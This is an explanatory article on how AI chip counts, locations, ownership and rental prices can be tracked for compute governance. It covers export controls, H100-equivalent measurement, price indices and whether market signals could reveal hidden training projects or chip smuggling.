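# What the location, price and allocation of AI chips reveal about who holds computing power

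## The chips, the markets they pass through and why governments want to track them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic that training and running AI models require. The best-known families are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Developers link thousands of these chips in data centres, and the resulting computing power, usually shortened to compute, is the most important physical input to advanced AI and the largest expense. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, puts chips and the computing time to run them at 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown exists.

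Demand for AI chips exceeds supply, and governments now treat them as strategic goods. The United States restricts their sale to China. The European Union imposes legal duties on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Both policies depend on knowing where the chips are and what people use them for, but no public register records this. Researchers and officials instead rely on prices, company and customs records kept for other purposes, satellite data and electricity meter readings.

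### From designer to user

Nvidia designs the Blackwell chip and sends the design to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which fabricates nearly all the world's AI chips, including those of Google, Amazon and AMD, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC relies on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron supplies the high-bandwidth memory, the most expensive component, and TSMC joins it to the processor in one package.

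These firms publish little about their chip volumes. Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter and has occasionally disclosed total shipments of a chip generation. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips sold by splitting Nvidia's revenue between products and dividing each share by an estimated average selling price. Google long kept all its TPUs for itself, so they had no market price. The closest public record is in the earnings reports of Broadcom, the partner that supplies them.

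The finished chip then goes to a server maker such as Dell, Supermicro or Foxconn, which mounts it on a board with others and adds ordinary processors, networking and cooling. Nvidia often bills these firms or a distributor, so the customer in its sales records can be a step or two removed from the data centre. When the server crosses a border, customs officers record its declared category, value, origin and destination. If the sale needs an export licence, the exporter also tells the licensing authority who the end user will be. Anyone planning to divert chips has to lie in these declarations or wait until the declared buyer has taken delivery.

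The buyer is usually a cloud company. It is either a hyperscaler (a giant such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google) or a neocloud (a younger firm, such as CoreWeave, that mainly rents out AI chips). If the company is publicly traded, it reports the purchase in its accounts, though typically in one sum with other equipment. The owner may use the chip itself, rent it to a developer, or lease it to a reseller who rents it out by the hour.

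Cloud providers keep far more detailed records. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists what they already log for billing and fraud detection: the type of accelerator, the chip-hours consumed, the network layout and the power draw. Each provider keeps its own logs, and nobody adds them up across providers. A company that runs chips in its own building produces no billing records. Outsiders therefore have coarse public figures for the designer's end of the supply chain but can't see the precise figures for the user's end.

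### Why compute looks governable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the standard statement of the argument that governments could steer AI through its chips. It credits Tim Hwang with drawing attention to the subject in 2018. The paper describes four properties that compute has and that data, algorithms and skilled people mostly lack. Later proposals for regulation and treaties rely on these properties, often describing them in the same words.

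Compute is detectable because training a large model takes thousands of chips in a building that draws a great deal of power. By one estimate the paper cites, only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can disconnect other users, and two people cannot use the same operations at the same moment. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm for free, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Compute is quantifiable because chips have published specifications and an inspector can count them. Finally, very few firms make the chips, so a government that can influence TSMC, ASML or Nvidia can influence almost everyone downstream.

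The last property, the industry's concentration, is the most likely to change over time. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics processors above 90%, using figures from 2021 to 2023. By late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia accounted for about two thirds of all AI computing capacity. The two shares have different denominators, so they don't show a decline, but the second does show that about a third of capacity came from other designers' chips. Huawei, which US controls cut off from TSMC, builds its Ascend chips through a separate manufacturing chain and accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. Ansari argues that the industry's concentration makes hardware-based rules practicable, but that this period is ending and the tools such rules need may take about as long to develop as the time that remains.

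Sastry and colleagues concede that compute alone does not determine what a model can do, that some specialised models could be dangerous with little of it, and that better algorithms lower the amount needed for a given capability. They add that running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, so small deployments escape notice. They also warn that monitoring can expose private and commercial information and concentrate power, and they would exempt small-scale computing.

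Ansari's objection is more about practice. Export controls rely on somebody being able to check who uses a chip after the sale, spot a shipment that moves on through a third country, and stop a barred customer from renting the same computing power online, but the controls don't provide any of those abilities. The 2024 argument holds best for a large cluster in a known building and applies much less to a pallet of servers in a freight warehouse, which draws no power and looks like any other pallet.

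### Counting in H100-equivalents

Chips differ too much for a plain count to mean anything, so most estimates convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent or H100e. The reference is Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, defines the conversion this way:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

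Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit performance because the major laboratories now commonly train and run models with 8-bit numbers.

The figure comes from specification sheets and omits memory. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 80 gigabytes of memory for the H100 and 141 for the H200, with bandwidth of 3.35 and 4.8 terabytes per second. The H200 counts as exactly one H100e because it has the same peak arithmetic speed, but it is clearly the better chip for answering users, since a language model doing that work has to read its parameters and the stored conversation from memory repeatedly. The unit also leaves out how fast chips pass data to one another, which matters whenever a model is too large for one chip, and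 how the chips are arranged. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* describes an Nvidia design that gets more out of a system, without changing its peak figures, by giving the memory-heavy and arithmetic-heavy phases of a job to separate groups of chips.

In November 2026, Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposed an index for inference, the running of finished models, that includes memory and communication between chips. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has about 262,000 tokens (word fragments) of stored context, according to a summary on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). On that measure, one Nvidia GB300 equals eight H200s, a much wider gap than in peak 8-bit operations. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*,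 calculated that the world's stock of AI chips grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 by the new index and 2.6-fold by the old one. Blackwell chips made up about 73% of the stock by the new index and 50% by the old one.

Measured by how many users each can serve, a company that bought Blackwells therefore looks considerably stronger than one that bought older or rival chips. But the newer index models potential capacity, and in a check with the Kimi K3 model, a GB300 delivered about half of what the index predicted. H100e is cruder, but anyone can recompute it from a data sheet, so it is reasonable to keep using it for totals while distrusting small differences between holders.

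### Four separate questions

How many chips exist, where they are, who owns them and who uses them are different questions, and evidence that helps answer one often does little to answer another.

Estimates of the number of AI chips depend on what is counted. Epoch AI tries to track chips delivered and ready for installation, some of which wait months for a building or a power connection, and it does not subtract retired chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that about three quarters of the computing performance in its dataset of large AI systems was in the United States and 15% was in China. It added that a system's location does not establish who uses it, since many are open to remote customers.

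The gap between who owns AI chips and who uses them is widest among the leading AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind's parent owns an enormous fleet, but outsiders cannot see how much of it goes to DeepMind and how much to cloud customers or other products. SpaceX, which built data centres for its own AI models, now rents part of them to Anthropic and to Google, even though Google is itself one of the largest owners of AI chips.

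If a Chinese developer rented servers in Malaysia from a company registered in Singapore, customs data would place the chips in Malaysia, company filings would link them to Singapore, and only the Singaporean company's billing records would link them to China.

### US controls on chip sales to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, runs the controls that make these distinctions matter. Their terms have changed often:

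- October 2022: BIS restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, along with chipmaking equipment.
- October 2023: BIS tightens the rules.
- April 2025: the government extends them to the H20, which, as the Institute for Progress notes, Nvidia had downgraded specifically to stay within the earlier limits. It partly relents later in the year.
- 8 December 2025: President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the much stronger H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government.
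- 15 January 2026: BIS publishes the terms for H200 sales.
- November 2026: a further rule reaches chips in data centres that sell computing power to Chinese companies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's January rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), moved the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips from a presumption of denial, under which officials refuse a licence by default, to case-by-case review. According to the bureau's announcement, the chips must be commercially available in the United States, an independent laboratory there must test them, and the Chinese buyer must have compliance procedures that include screening its own customers.

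Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out that the easier terms cover only exports from the United States, and that shipments from anywhere else still face a presumption of denial. Since TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, an H200 for a Chinese buyer has to enter the United States first. Mayer Brown (2026) describes a presidential proclamation from the same week that puts a 25% tariff on covered chips imported for customers abroad. The rate matches the share of revenue that Trump had announced in December, and ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* treats the two as parts of one policy. A lawful H200 therefore reaches China with an import entry, a laboratory report, a licence and a screening file, while a smuggled one has at best a false declaration.

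### What tracking is for

The most immediate use of tracking is to enforce those controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025. A range that wide can inform debate about whether the policy works, but investigators need evidence about particular shipments and their buyers.

Tracking chips could also help governments apply compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and it then requires risk assessments and incident reports. A 2023 US executive order required reports from developers above a threshold and from operators of clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari observes that regulators in both places relied on companies' self-reported figures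 and had no independent way to check them. Chip records could provide one. An H100 peaks at about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, so the US cluster threshold was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. At 40% of that peak, a training run of 10^25 operations takes roughly 145,000 chip-days, or 1,600 H100s running for three months.

The most demanding use of chip tracking, checking whether countries keep an agreement to limit AI development, is still hypothetical. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips from the factory onward over searching for secret data centres. They argue that covert sites may be hard to find and that developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, whereas all the chips come through a narrow supply chain. Inspectors would count the chips, check that they stay in place,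 and compare each data centre's log of its work with the chip-hours it had available. A country would pass if its unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden training run.

That standard allows little error. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock above 15 million H100e at the start of 2026, and 1,600 chips are about 0.01% of that. If a treaty used the EU's threshold, that many chips could cross it in a few months. In most of Epoch AI's own sales estimates, the top of the range is about twice the bottom.

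## What a price can reveal in theory

Estimates of the chip stock come out months late and with wide margins of error, but the price of renting a chip for an hour can change from one day to the next. Prices might therefore give earlier warning of a secret project. If a government or company quietly took a large number of chips, the remaining chips should become scarcer and more expensive, and someone watching the market might notice. Whether that would work depends on how big the project is compared with the market, and on how much of the market responds to price.

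In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) explained how a price can reflect facts that no single person knows. Thousands of people each know a little about who needs a material, how badly they need it, and how much sits unused, and no central office could collect all of this in time. In his example, somebody finds a new use for tin, or a source of supply disappears. The price rises, and users everywhere economise on tin or switch to substitutes, though almost none of them know what happened. Hayek thought it "very significant that it does not matter" which of the two events made tin scarcer.

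It matters a great deal to an investigator, who, unlike users of tin, needs to know who is buying and why. A higher rental price for H100s is evidence that H100s have become scarcer, but it doesn't identify the buyers. Even a detailed market report may not name them. Shanghai Metals Market's *H200 Cluster Demand Emerges, Whole-machine Warranty Premium*, from September 2026, describes a buyer looking for 16 servers with eight H200s each to train a model of 300 billion parameters, and even specifies the drives and network cards. It identifies the buyer only as "a digital technology enterprise". The report's rental price index was flat that day.

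### Demand or supply

It is hard to tell from a price why it rose, just as it is hard to tell who is buying. Supply and demand together determine the price, so the price alone can't show which of them changed. Economists call this the identification problem.

The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* reports that the price of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation chip, rose from $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 to $16,000 in August 2026. The article attributes the rise to the rush to build data centres and a shortage of memory chips, which the research firm TrendForce expects to last through 2027. A hidden buyer stockpiling the RTX PRO 6000 would also have pushed up its price.

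The usual way to separate the two causes is to look at quantities. If price and quantity rise together, demand has probably grown; if the price rises while the quantity falls, supply has probably shrunk. This works poorly for AI chips because supply can hardly respond within a few months. According to Xing's *AI Token Futures Market* (2026), building a data centre takes 18 to 36 months and expanding TSMC's chip production takes about 24. When tenants already occupy every available chip, extra demand changes who holds the chips but not how many are in use. The total stock also keeps growing, so a supply problem means slower growth than buyers expected, and nobody publishes those expectations. Rough quantity estimates can still help explain prices across the whole market. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to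 produce them, which supports the view that demand is the main cause of this year's higher prices.

A case from December 2026 is harder to interpret. SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for renting B300 and GB300 chips, the newer Blackwells, had fallen by 10% in November. According to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*, Elon Musk replied that SpaceX was seeing prices rise significantly for large blocks of chips with good networking, and fall only for blocks below about 5,000 chips where network speed mattered little. Musk was trying to rent such chips at the time, and his company also rents out its own, so he is not a neutral observer. But if he is right, the average price fell while the market for the large, well-networked blocks that a large training project would need became tighter. New small clusters or the departure of small tenants could explain the fall.

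Analysts sometimes attribute a price rise to particular buyers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) names Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely causes of an increase of about 30% in the price of a chip-hour. It identified them from their revenue growth, OpenAI's disclosures of its data-centre power, and a series of announced cloud deals, rather than from the price itself. This approach would have missed a buyer that announced nothing.

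### How far one buyer can move the price

The size of the effect depends on the elasticities of demand and supply. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the amount buyers want falls when the price rises by 1%, and the elasticity of supply is the percentage by which the amount sellers offer rises.

Suppose renters currently hold Q chips and a new project wants X more. The price rises by some fraction p until enough chips come free. Existing renters give up about Q × D × p chips, where D is the elasticity of demand written as a positive number, and owners offer about Q × S × p extra, where S is the elasticity of supply. Together these have to cover the project's needs, so X = Q × p × (S + D), and therefore:

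p = (X ÷ Q) ÷ (S + D)

For small changes, the proportional price change, p, is approximately the extra demand, X, as a share of the market, divided by the sum of the two elasticities. If Y expected chips also fail to arrive, renters and owners have to make up X + Y chips between them, so X + Y replaces X in the formula. Even someone who observed p and knew both elasticities and the size of the market could work out only X + Y, not X or Y separately.

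Nobody seems to have measured these elasticities for AI chips. S is probably close to zero in the short run because data centres take so long to build. For D, the nearest evidence comes from ordinary cloud computing. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026), a study of cryptocurrency mining, collects three estimates: 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud in 2013, between 0.63 and 0.94 in a recent study of different groups of virtual machines (rented shares of a server), and about 0.5 in another. Values of 1 and 0.5 for the sum of S and D are therefore reasonable assumptions, but only for an example.

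Suppose the secret project rents 100,000 H100e from a world rental pool of 9 million, or 1.1% of the pool. Both figures are assumptions. The pool figure is a little under half of the roughly 20 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. The project would raise the price by about 1% if the elasticities sum to 1, and by about 2% if they sum to 0.5. Measured AI's *Neoclouds* gives a one-year rate of $2.65 an hour for an H100 in May 2026, so the increase would be between three and six cents an hour.

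No one could detect a change that small when contract prices can move by 10% in a month. Deliveries of new chips alone would hide it. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and a pool of 9 million H100e growing at that rate gains 100,000 roughly every four days. A delay of less than a week in new supply would therefore have the same effect on prices as the secret project.

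Low elasticities make the price respond more to the project, but they magnify every other disturbance by the same factor, so the project is no easier to distinguish. Xing expects demand to become less sensitive to price as businesses build AI into their products, and price swings to grow as a result. The project would then move the price more, but the price would be no more reliable as a sign of it.

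The price rises much more if existing tenants have locked up most of the pool. If only 5% of it, or 450,000 H100e, is open to new renters, the project takes more than a fifth of what is available, which is too large a share for the approximation. If no further chips come onto the market, all the other renters must share the remaining 350,000. The price then rises by 29% with a constant demand elasticity of 1, and by 65% with an elasticity of 0.5. Existing tenants might sublet at such prices and limit the rise, although SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found in early 2026 that customers with on-demand chips were holding on to them despite higher prices. Anyone following the market would notice a jump of that size, but would not know whether it came from one new tenant, forty new tenants or the late opening of a large data centre.

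### Where the link between price and use breaks

All of this assumes that the project bids for its chips in an open market, and many of the largest users don't.

Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If Google moved 100,000 H100e from recommending videos to a secret training run, it would pay no rent for them. The move would affect market prices only if Google then rented replacements or offered less capacity to its cloud customers. Prices would be equally unlikely to reveal a secret training run by a government using chips it had bought years earlier.

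The rental price may not reveal a large private transfer of computing power, even when the recipient pays for it. In 2026 xAI, Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100e. The tenant and the chips entered the rental market together, so in the formula X is 300,000 and Y is minus 300,000. The predicted price change is therefore zero, even though the transfer is three times the size of the secret project.

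Rationing weakens the link between demand and price further up the supply chain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, Chinese customers have ordered more than 6 million of one card that complies with US export rules, at least twice what Nvidia could reportedly make in 2027. Nvidia also has a whitelist of buyers in Asia, and has reportedly told its cloud partners that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese firms. When a seller allocates goods this way, another order may lengthen the queue without raising the price.

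Hayek noticed that where quoted prices are rigid, much of the adjustment happens through the other terms of the contract. That fits the rental market well. SemiAnalysis knew of only a few neoclouds still offering one-year rentals, and some of them wanted up to 100% of the contract's value in advance. Terms can also depend on who the customer is. Tom's Hardware relays a proposal that Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, pay 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer would. Prepayments and waiting times may therefore be better signs of scarcity than the hourly rate, but the two parties usually keep them private.

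Buyers who sign long contracts also agree on a price well before they use some of the computing power. According to Bajarin (2026), *Neoclouds and the Three Business Models*, CoreWeave ended 2025 with $66.8 billion of signed business still to deliver. Measured AI describes the neoclouds' large deals as private agreements lasting several years, the biggest of them for roughly 100,000 chips. Tencent has leased the same number from Oracle in Southeast Asia. A secret project on the scale of the example would probably sign a similar contract, perhaps long before the chips were running. Any effect on prices would come at the signing and might never reach the hourly rate.

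A project that can't find H200s may also take B200s or Google's TPUs instead, which spreads its demand over several prices. Yet the chips are not close enough substitutes to form a single market. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that by October 2026 H200 rents had risen 160% since January, while H100 rents had risen only 35%. Converting everything into H100e would hide this difference, because the unit measures only peak arithmetic speed. Hayek similarly complained that official statistics lump together things that differ in location and quality. Separate prices for each chip and cluster size would reveal more than an average does, but among dozens of price series, some will always be jumping for innocent reasons.

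### How share prices produced suspects in the arms trade

In one well-known case, economists used prices to look for illegal trade down to the level of individual companies. In *Detecting Illegal Arms Trade*, DellaVigna and La Ferrara (2009) studied 153 listed weapons makers and eight countries under United Nations arms embargoes between 1990 and 2005. They picked 18 sudden events that made a conflict worse or calmer, such as a coup attempt in Sierra Leone and the killing of a rebel leader in Angola.

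When fighting worsens in a country under an arms embargo, a law-abiding arms maker loses a little because it must wait longer to sell there again. A company that is breaking the embargo gains because its customers need more weapons. If well-informed investors know or suspect which companies are breaking the embargo, the two groups' share prices should move in opposite directions, and the design relies on that difference.

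The study measured each company's abnormal return over the three days around each event, meaning the change in its share price beyond what the movement of its national stock market would predict. It then compared companies by the level of corruption in their home countries, reasoning that breaking an embargo is less risky where officials are corrupt. Events that worsened a conflict lowered the shares of companies in less corrupt countries by an average of 0.42 percentage points and raised those of companies in more corrupt countries by 0.73. In the more corrupt group, returns had the predicted sign in 13 of the 18 events.

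A correlation alone would fit other explanations, so the checks matter as much as the result. The paper repeats the analysis 396 times with the returns shifted to days before or after the real events, and finds a gap between the two groups as large as the true one only once. It also examines 33 conflict events with no embargo in force. If the shares were responding to worldwide demand for arms, or to lawful sales to neighbouring countries, the same gap should have appeared in those events, but it didn't.

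The evidence is much weaker for individual companies. The paper reports 23 "chains", in which a company's shares reacted suspiciously at least twice in the same conflict, across 19 companies. It names none of them and suggests using the method to choose whom to investigate. That caution looks right, because chance could account for more than half of the suspicious reactions. By the paper's counts, about 150 of some 1,840 pairings of a company with an event gave a suspicious reaction, or 8%, while its 10% significance threshold should produce false alarms in the suspicious direction about 5% of the time. Nobody could check the list against known offenders either, since the UN's reports mostly named brokers and none of the companies in the sample.

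Still, the method yields a list of companies, because each of the 153 share prices compared belongs to one named firm. A commodity price could not identify companies in this way. The price of rifles in Liberia would have risen with the fighting no matter who supplied them, just as the rental price of an H100 rises no matter who the new tenant is.

### What a similar test for chips would need

The nearest equivalent would track the share prices of companies that handle AI chips around events that suddenly change the value of diverted chips. A surprise tightening of US export controls should lower the share price of a distributor with lawful sales to China and raise that of one with a smuggling business. A surprise loosening, such as President Trump's announcement on H200 sales in December 2025, should do the reverse.

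Each event needs a clear date on which investors learned of it. Nvidia's 51% rule would be useless here because, according to Tom's Hardware, the company's partners received it as verbal instructions. There have also been few major changes to the controls since 2022, and AI shares move sharply for so many other reasons that three days of returns around any one change would be very noisy.

The companies also have to be small enough for illegal sales to matter to their value. The median arms maker in the more corrupt countries was worth $150 million, and DellaVigna and La Ferrara estimated that it earned less than $2 million a year from breaking an embargo. The gap they found between the two groups, 1.15 percentage points, comes to about $1.7 million for a company of that size. For a company worth a trillion dollars, it would be $11.5 billion. So the test might suit small listed server distributors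 and regional cloud firms, but not Nvidia or Microsoft, or shell companies, which have no publicly traded shares.

The hardest part would be distinguishing the two predictions. When Washington bars a chip from China, some Chinese demand moves to data centres abroad, so a Malaysian cloud company that legally rents to Chinese customers gains along with the smugglers. The arms study dealt with this kind of problem by looking at conflicts without an embargo. A chip study would need comparable events that raise Chinese demand for computing power without changing the rules, perhaps releases of popular Chinese models.

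A successful test would give customs officers a shortlist of sellers and middlemen to examine. The final user might be a military laboratory or a private developer with no publicly traded shares, so identifying it would require the seller's invoices or the cloud provider's customer records.

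## Rental prices: how the indices are built and what they have shown

The price of renting an H100 depends on the length of the contract, the number of chips and the amount paid in advance. Large tenants negotiate these terms in private, so the companies that publish rental prices rely heavily on smaller and shorter deals, which are easier to observe. These companies' figures for the same chip in the same month can differ widely.

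### Three rental markets

SemiAnalysis, a research firm, divides the market by the length of the rental commitment. The firm also takes part in this market by selling price data and helping AI companies find chips to rent.

The shortest rentals are on-demand (no commitment), spot (spare capacity that the provider can take back) and contracts of less than three months. Runpod and Lambda have made a business of these rentals, but many other providers offer them only on capacity left over from longer leases.

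Contracts of three months to about three years come next. Smaller laboratories and start-ups that build AI products mostly rent for one to three years. SemiAnalysis considers the one-year contract the most sensitive sign of a shortage because it attracts both ordinary companies and large buyers whose main supply has run short.

The leading AI developers dominate the four- and five-year contracts. A single contract may cover 50 or 100 megawatts, or roughly 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and the developer often helps to design the cluster. The neocloud can borrow against the signed contract for the same number of years. Sometimes a hyperscaler signs the lease and resells the computing power to the developer, because lenders trust the hyperscaler's credit. The lease then names the hyperscaler as the tenant, not the developer that uses the chips.

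Most of the money is in these longer contracts. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, a five-year lease on 24,000 chips is worth about $3.2 billion, while a start-up that rents eight chips for a week pays about $4,000. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, also states in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) its preliminary understanding that private agreements account for most of the market's economic value and usually remain undisclosed.

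### How the index makers work

Silicon Data, a start-up, compiles the indices that CME Group, the Chicago-based exchange company, wants to use for futures contracts. CME Group (2026) describes the indices as daily benchmarks of on-demand rates, and Newcomer's *Compute Crunch* reports that Silicon Data combines around 100 sources. Don Wilson, the founder of the trading firm DRW, says the data come from numerous neoclouds and from Compute Exchange, a marketplace for chips, and don't depend on the prices of a few hyperscalers. He also calls the indices robust, but he is not a neutral judge. *Can't Get Enough 'Compute'* (Kutler, 2026) reports that DRW has invested in Silicon Data and that Wilson co-founded Compute Exchange, which has the same chief executive as Silicon Data, Carmen Li.

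Ornn, a rival start-up, publishes the Ornn Compute Price Index and arranges short-term rentals between data centres and start-ups. As a broker, it can learn what its customers actually pay, which a company that only collects listed prices cannot. But it also makes money from the market it measures.

SemiAnalysis has two H100 rental price indices. The first covers one-year contracts and comes from a monthly survey of more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers. SemiAnalysis publishes the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile of prices and checks it against transaction records and deals it arranged itself.

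The second is an hourly composite. According to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the company collects prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds, marketplaces and aggregators, reduces them to one price per provider per hour, and takes a weighted average. It prefers sources whose prices move with the market over those with static price lists. For the H100, it also blends in the contract survey, introducing each new result gradually so that the index doesn't jump.

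This composite gives hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds and marketplaces, while Silicon Data, by Wilson's account, avoids relying on hyperscalers. The weighting alone can produce a large difference between indices. If hyperscalers charge $6 an hour for a chip and neoclouds charge $2.50, an index weighted 60% to hyperscalers and 40% to neoclouds comes out at $4.60, and one weighted 20% to hyperscalers and 80% to neoclouds comes out at $3.20.

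SemiAnalysis's safeguards also affect how quickly its composite can respond. The system rejects a provider's price if it jumps implausibly far in one step. If a provider's price is missing for an hour, the system carries the last one forward for a limited time. When a source leaves the index, the index level is not supposed to change. These rules guard against errors and crude manipulation, but they could also delay or hide a real shortage, in which providers sell out and stop quoting prices, or raise them suddenly.

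### H100 prices from 2023 to 2026

SemiAnalysis's price history shows both of its own series next to the on-demand price. All figures are in dollars per chip-hour.

| Period | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | – | 2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | – | 2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 4.77 | 3.90 | 2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.91 | 2.85–3.15 | 1.90–2.10 |
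| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.34 | 2.50–3.00 | 1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 |
| February 2026 | 2.83 | Sold out | 1.80–2.35 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | Sold out | 2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | Sold out | 2.10–2.70 |

In the second half of 2023, the composite was two and a half times the bottom of the range for one-year rentals. Part of the gap is the price of flexibility, since one-year customers give up the right to leave early and typically pay 25% in advance. In the second quarter of 2024, on-demand chips cost about 65% more than the middle of the one-year range. The composite was higher still, probably because it gives extra weight to hyperscalers.

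The measured fall in the H100's rental price depends on the series used. Between late 2023 and March 2026, the composite fell by 58%, while the middle of the price range for one-year contracts fell by 21%. An investor who relied on the composite would have overestimated the fall in the chip's earnings from one-year contracts.

Prices for newer chips have differed even more. Ornn's index for the B200, a Blackwell chip, rose from $2.31 in early March 2026 to $4.95 about six weeks later, according to the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026). Around the same time, SemiAnalysis described customers competing to pay $14 for B200 spot capacity on Amazon's cloud, roughly three to six times Ornn's figures. Tunguz also found that the gap between the cheapest and most expensive B200 providers had more than doubled since September 2025.

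The one-year price of renting an H100 fell from a midpoint of about $3.05 in early 2023 to a low of $1.70 in October 2025, then rose to $2.40 in April 2026. Measured AI's one-year figure for May was $2.65, though it comes from a different publisher and may not be strictly comparable. Until late 2025, most people in the industry had expected H100 rents to fall a long way as Blackwell chips arrived.

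The latest reading, the 35% rise since January, is from late October 2026 and doesn't include a dollar price. Asianet Newsable reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz calculated it from Ornn's data, which also showed a 120% rise for the B200. Even the six-year-old A100 rose in price. Every chip in the analysis rented for 9% to 143% more than it would have if its price had declined in a straight line over a six-year life. Andreessen Horowitz led Ornn's funding round in June, so it has an interest in both the index and the demand for chips. However, SemiAnalysis's survey, which doesn't depend on Ornn, also shows prices rising.

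### What happened in early 2026

SemiAnalysis's composite index did not reflect the tightening of the H100 market from January to March 2026. The index went from $2.82 to $2.83 to $2.80, while on-demand H100s sold out and the midpoint of the one-year range rose by 32%.

The way providers set on-demand prices explains much of this. They usually choose a price, leave it unchanged for a long time, and let the number of occupied chips vary. Suppose a provider offers 1,000 H100s at $2.60 an hour each, and tenants occupy 700 in December and 990 in February. Demand has grown by about 40%, but the price is still $2.60. The provider may raise it later if it decides the chips would stay occupied at a higher price. SemiAnalysis therefore considers utilisation, the share of chips in use, the best frequently updated indicator of on-demand demand, and it found that posted prices often change only after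 contract prices have moved.

Still, the flat composite is a little surprising. SemiAnalysis tries to exclude static price lists and blends the contract survey into the H100 figure, so the rise in one-year rents should have pulled the index up. Either the survey had too little weight to matter or falling prices elsewhere offset the rise, but SemiAnalysis keeps the exact weights private.

Ornn's B200 price also lagged the change in availability. SemiAnalysis wrote that by March it was becoming impossible to find B200s for any length of time, but Ornn's price was only $2.31 in early March and more than doubled over the next six weeks.

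Utilisation can't rise above 100%, so once on-demand chips had sold out in February, it could not show that the shortage was still getting worse in March. The worsening showed in the one-year rental price, which rose by another 13% that month. Waiting times also reflected the shortage. SemiAnalysis reported that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

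Most providers have little reason to publish their utilisation, but an outsider can measure it roughly by trying to rent. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, a tiny order by the standards of a large laboratory, half the providers it asked had nothing left. Sending the same request to the same providers every week would produce a crude but useful index of scarcity.

### Why prices rose

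SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks in many steps and use far more computing power than a chat does. Its best evidence is Anthropic's annualised revenue, which grew from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion about a quarter later, largely because of demand for its models and its programming agent, Claude Code. That growth fits the timing of the price rise and is large enough that it could have contributed to it.

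The link between demand from agents and H100 rents is less certain, because Anthropic gets most of its computing power through large long-term deals. SemiAnalysis reports that the big laboratories were also renting on shorter contracts to top up their supply, and were renewing their old H100 clusters, some for four years, instead of releasing them. Demand from agents could plausibly have reached the one-year market this way, but SemiAnalysis does not say how many chips were involved.

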